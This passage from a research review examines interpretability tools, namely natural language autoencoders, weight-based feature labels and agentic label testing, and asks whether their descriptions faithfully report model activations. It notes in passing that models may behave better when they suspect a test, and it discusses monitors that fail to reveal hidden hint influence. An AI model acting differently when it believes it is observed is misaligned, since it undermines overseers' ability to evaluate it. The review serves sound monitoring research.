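The descriptions could mention invoices wherever they originally mentioned trains, and every reconstruction could still be the same. The penalty on changes of style makes such a wholesale swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence against a hidden code. A few words with odd private meanings, like Gemma's use of "lack" for brevity, would be harder to detect.

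### How much of the text is true

If false statements made reconstruction worse, training would tend to remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect on reconstruction by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim about the input text was true. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were noisy. The researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

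Deleting a false claim related to the text also harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. This may be because a false detail can carry correct information about the topic. For example, if a verbalizer names the wrong king from the right dynasty, the name still gives the reconstructor correct information about the dynasty.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such details are in four systems that Anthropic released for open models. A DeepSeek model split the descriptions into separate claims and compared each claim with the source text. It also answered questions about the text after reading only the description, and tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

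| Subject | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One example shows how both results are possible. The source text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming but gives three wrong names, all invented. The verbalizer seems to have read the topic from the activation and filled in the details from its own predictions, much as the verbalizers did in the experiments with invented people.

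When Lek and colleagues trained three such systems themselves, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's team saw a flat rate, and differences in the models or judges could explain the conflict. Lek and colleagues then replaced the reward with one that measures how well a description helps remove noise from an activation. To see why this might help, suppose activations point north, south, east or west equally often. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the original reward gives it no credit because the average of east and west is zero, while the new reward does give it credit. In the Gemma system, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61%, while the descriptions remained about as informative. Part of the confabulation therefore depends on the training objective and is not an unavoidable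 result of using copies.

A description can also be faithful to the activation without being supported by the text. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activation already seemed to encode the planned last word, "rabbit". A description that mentioned the plan could be faithful even though the text so far didn't mention a rabbit. Conversely, a verbalizer can work out a true fact about the text that the activation doesn't contain. The figure of 76% to 93% therefore measures how far readers can trust the descriptions as accounts of the text. The error rate for claims about the subject's internal state could be higher or lower.

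Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded verifiably true claims in the descriptions and penalized verifiably false ones. This substantially reduced false claims about the text. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method can also train the judging model's own misconceptions directly into the descriptions, and it can't be applied to claims that nobody can verify.

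Their better evidence comes from facts recorded by other people. They gave the subject, Qwen3-8B, essays by writers with nine native languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. They also asked it for the ages of bloggers and the periods of old books. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. The correct answers did not depend on any model's output, so the descriptions must have contained real information that Qwen could not otherwise put into words.

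### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction does not test whether a description correctly explains what an activation does. The description only has to identify the activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it.

They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The words alone may be enough to locate the activation, in which case deleting the claim won't change the score. Replacing the claim with a false purpose, such as judging the reader's social class, will change the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the estimate of the activation. A false purpose that produces the same estimate would therefore score as well as the true one.

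Šekrst and Geld accept that claims about purpose sometimes affect reconstruction, but they argue that the score depends on where such a claim moves the estimate, not on whether the claim is true. They also note that the deletion test covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

Their main case is a description that attributes to Claude the belief that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took such descriptions seriously because models may behave better when they suspect a test. Since nobody can observe the belief, they looked for changes in the descriptions under three conditions:

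- **Tests and real use.** They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with real conversations. For each transcript, a model checked descriptions of 50 random tokens for signs that Claude suspected a test. More than 5% of transcripts had such signs in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** They added a direction to Claude's activations that they had derived by comparing a prompt announcing a test with a similar prompt that did not. Adding it made the signs more common, and subtracting it made them rarer.
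- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. The signs became rarer or stayed at the same level in all 11.

These results make it very likely that the descriptions track something real, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it need not be a belief. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same direction under all three conditions.

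In Anthropic's own results, the method flagged two of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. Claude had no special reason to think it was being tested in them, which supports the view that the descriptions can reflect a conversation's topic rather than Claude's beliefs. A better experiment would compare real conversations about testing with realistic tests that never mention testing. If the descriptions report Claude's beliefs, they should not mention a test in either case, unless Claude has recognized that a realistic test is a test.

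*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found much the same gap in an experiment where a model read a description and tried to pick the true account of a conversation from a set. The other accounts had one or two altered claims. With the descriptions, the model closed only 12% of the distance between chance and perfect performance for a Qwen subject and about 25% for a Gemma one. With the transcript, it closed 92% to 100%. The descriptions were, however, good for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

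The study also tested whether the descriptions would reveal if a hint in the prompt had caused the subject's answer, which the transcript does not settle. The researcher determined whether the hint was the cause by running the subject again without it. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on another Qwen model and saw no improvement after the early part of training. They suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind. The probe's success makes that less likely as a general explanation and suggests that verbalizers leave out some of what they could report.

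Šekrst and Geld want researchers to present the two kinds of claim separately and to treat any claim about a state's purpose as a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. They propose editing the claim and checking whether the edit changes the reconstruction. If it does, researchers would use the difference to steer the subject and judge the claim by how the subject then behaves.

### Changing activations and watching the subject

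Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as an example of the kind of test they prefer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and a feature labeled "Texas" was active while it produced the answer. When researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been badly wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

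The answer is a single word, so no model has to judge the result. But someone has to use judgment earlier, when choosing which features to swap based on their labels. The features also came from a replacement network that imitates Claude, while Claude itself gave the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same approach on the rhyming couplet. They edited the description of the activation before the second line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making related changes such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the team added the difference Δ to the subject's activation at a chosen strength α:

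h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of its attempts. But the edit contained those words, so it might have made them more likely without changing any plan.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting difference made Claude give odd numbers more often. The edit did not have to include the word "odd". But Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. In both experiments a copy of the subject model interpreted the edited words, though the resulting number or rhyme needed no interpretation.

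The effects are harder to interpret for ordinary feature labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the subject model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini read the first feature's label and tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched it. For one group of Gemma features, it chose correctly for 49% of the labels based on activating passages and 57% of those based on the words a feature promotes, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

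This test relies on GPT-4o mini for both the labels and the verdicts, and a label that is only roughly right can easily pass it. If amplifying the lateness feature produces text about late fees and missed deadlines, the label "delays in public transport" will still seem to fit that text better than text about algebra or soup. The test would be harder if it compared the feature with its closest neighbors, or if people did the matching, because they may not share the judge's associations.

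Successful steering does not prove that a feature is one of the subject model's own units. On a test of precise edits to a model's behavior, the partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues built scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Steering also can't reveal a shared blind spot. Amplifying the Einstein feature would presumably produce more talk of Einstein, whether or not he made the statements that activate the feature.

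### Reading a feature from the weights

A feature's connections to the rest of the subject can be informative without any example passages. In a sparse autoencoder, each feature has a direction e that reads from the activation and a direction d that writes to it. Liu and Deng compare both with the subject's vocabulary:

words that trigger the feature: W_E · e
words that the feature promotes: W_U · norm(d)

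W_E and W_U are the matrices the subject model uses to read and predict words, and norm is the rescaling it applies before predicting a word. Each product of a matrix and a feature's vector gives every word in the vocabulary a score. One Gemma feature had "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top words. No explainer chose these words, so they can't reflect an explainer's expectations.

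Liu and Deng then checked whether such features affect the subject as predicted. They switched each feature off in the passage where it was most active and measured the change in the score of its top word. For comparison, they switched off a feature that was active at the same point but had no coherent word list. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. They used a Llama model's judgments of which word lists were coherent only to compare them with the results of their formula. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

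*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a labeling method called WeightLens. It works on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of part of a layer. The method finds words with unusually strong connections to a feature, keeps those that activate the feature when the subject model is run on them, and merges different forms of the same word to produce the label.

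In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, WeightLens labels scored 0.47 for clarity, compared with 0.28 for labels from Neuronpedia. They did slightly worse on purity, which measures whether a feature responds only to what its label describes. The clarity test still relies on a model to write new text from each label. WeightLens works only for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. For the others, the researchers trace which earlier words and features contributed to an activation, but they then need GPT-4o mini to summarize the patterns.

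Word lists prevent only some kinds of projection. The lateness feature might yield "late", "overdue", "delayed" and "unpaid", which would make a label about trains much less tempting. But a person or model who wants a short label still has to decide what the words have in common, and may settle on the nearest familiar concept.

### Agents that try to refute a label

Explainers usually write a label once, without feedback on whether it failed. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* tests and revises its labels. For each candidate label, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the subject model, and proposes new labels that address the failures. It ranks the candidates by seven measures, including detection and fuzzing scores.

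The first label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology. After several rounds, the four best labels all mentioned informal French, which the first had missed. The language of the passages was apparently less obvious to describe than their topic. Checking against real activations corrected the label even though the same language model had written both versions. For another feature, labels about computer code and labels about medical research did about equally well, and the agent reported that no single label was adequate.

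The overall results don't establish that revision improved the labels. A revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agent could make up to four revisions, and if all five labels for a feature were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. That rate would be lower for features where the agent stopped early, so the figures don't rule out an improvement. A fairer comparison would test the original label against only the final revision, on passages that neither had influenced.

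The agent's judgment also limits which errors the activations can reveal, because the agent writes the test passages. Suppose a feature labeled as being about trains also activates on unpaid invoices. If the agent never thinks to test a passage about an unpaid invoice, it won't find evidence against the label. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding randomly chosen passages that activate the feature, including some that activate it only weakly. If the agent and the model it is studying share a misconception, even a determined attempt to refute a label can end up confirming it. An agent testing the label "quotations from Albert Einstein" might use a famous line misattributed to him, expect the feature to activate, and find that it does.
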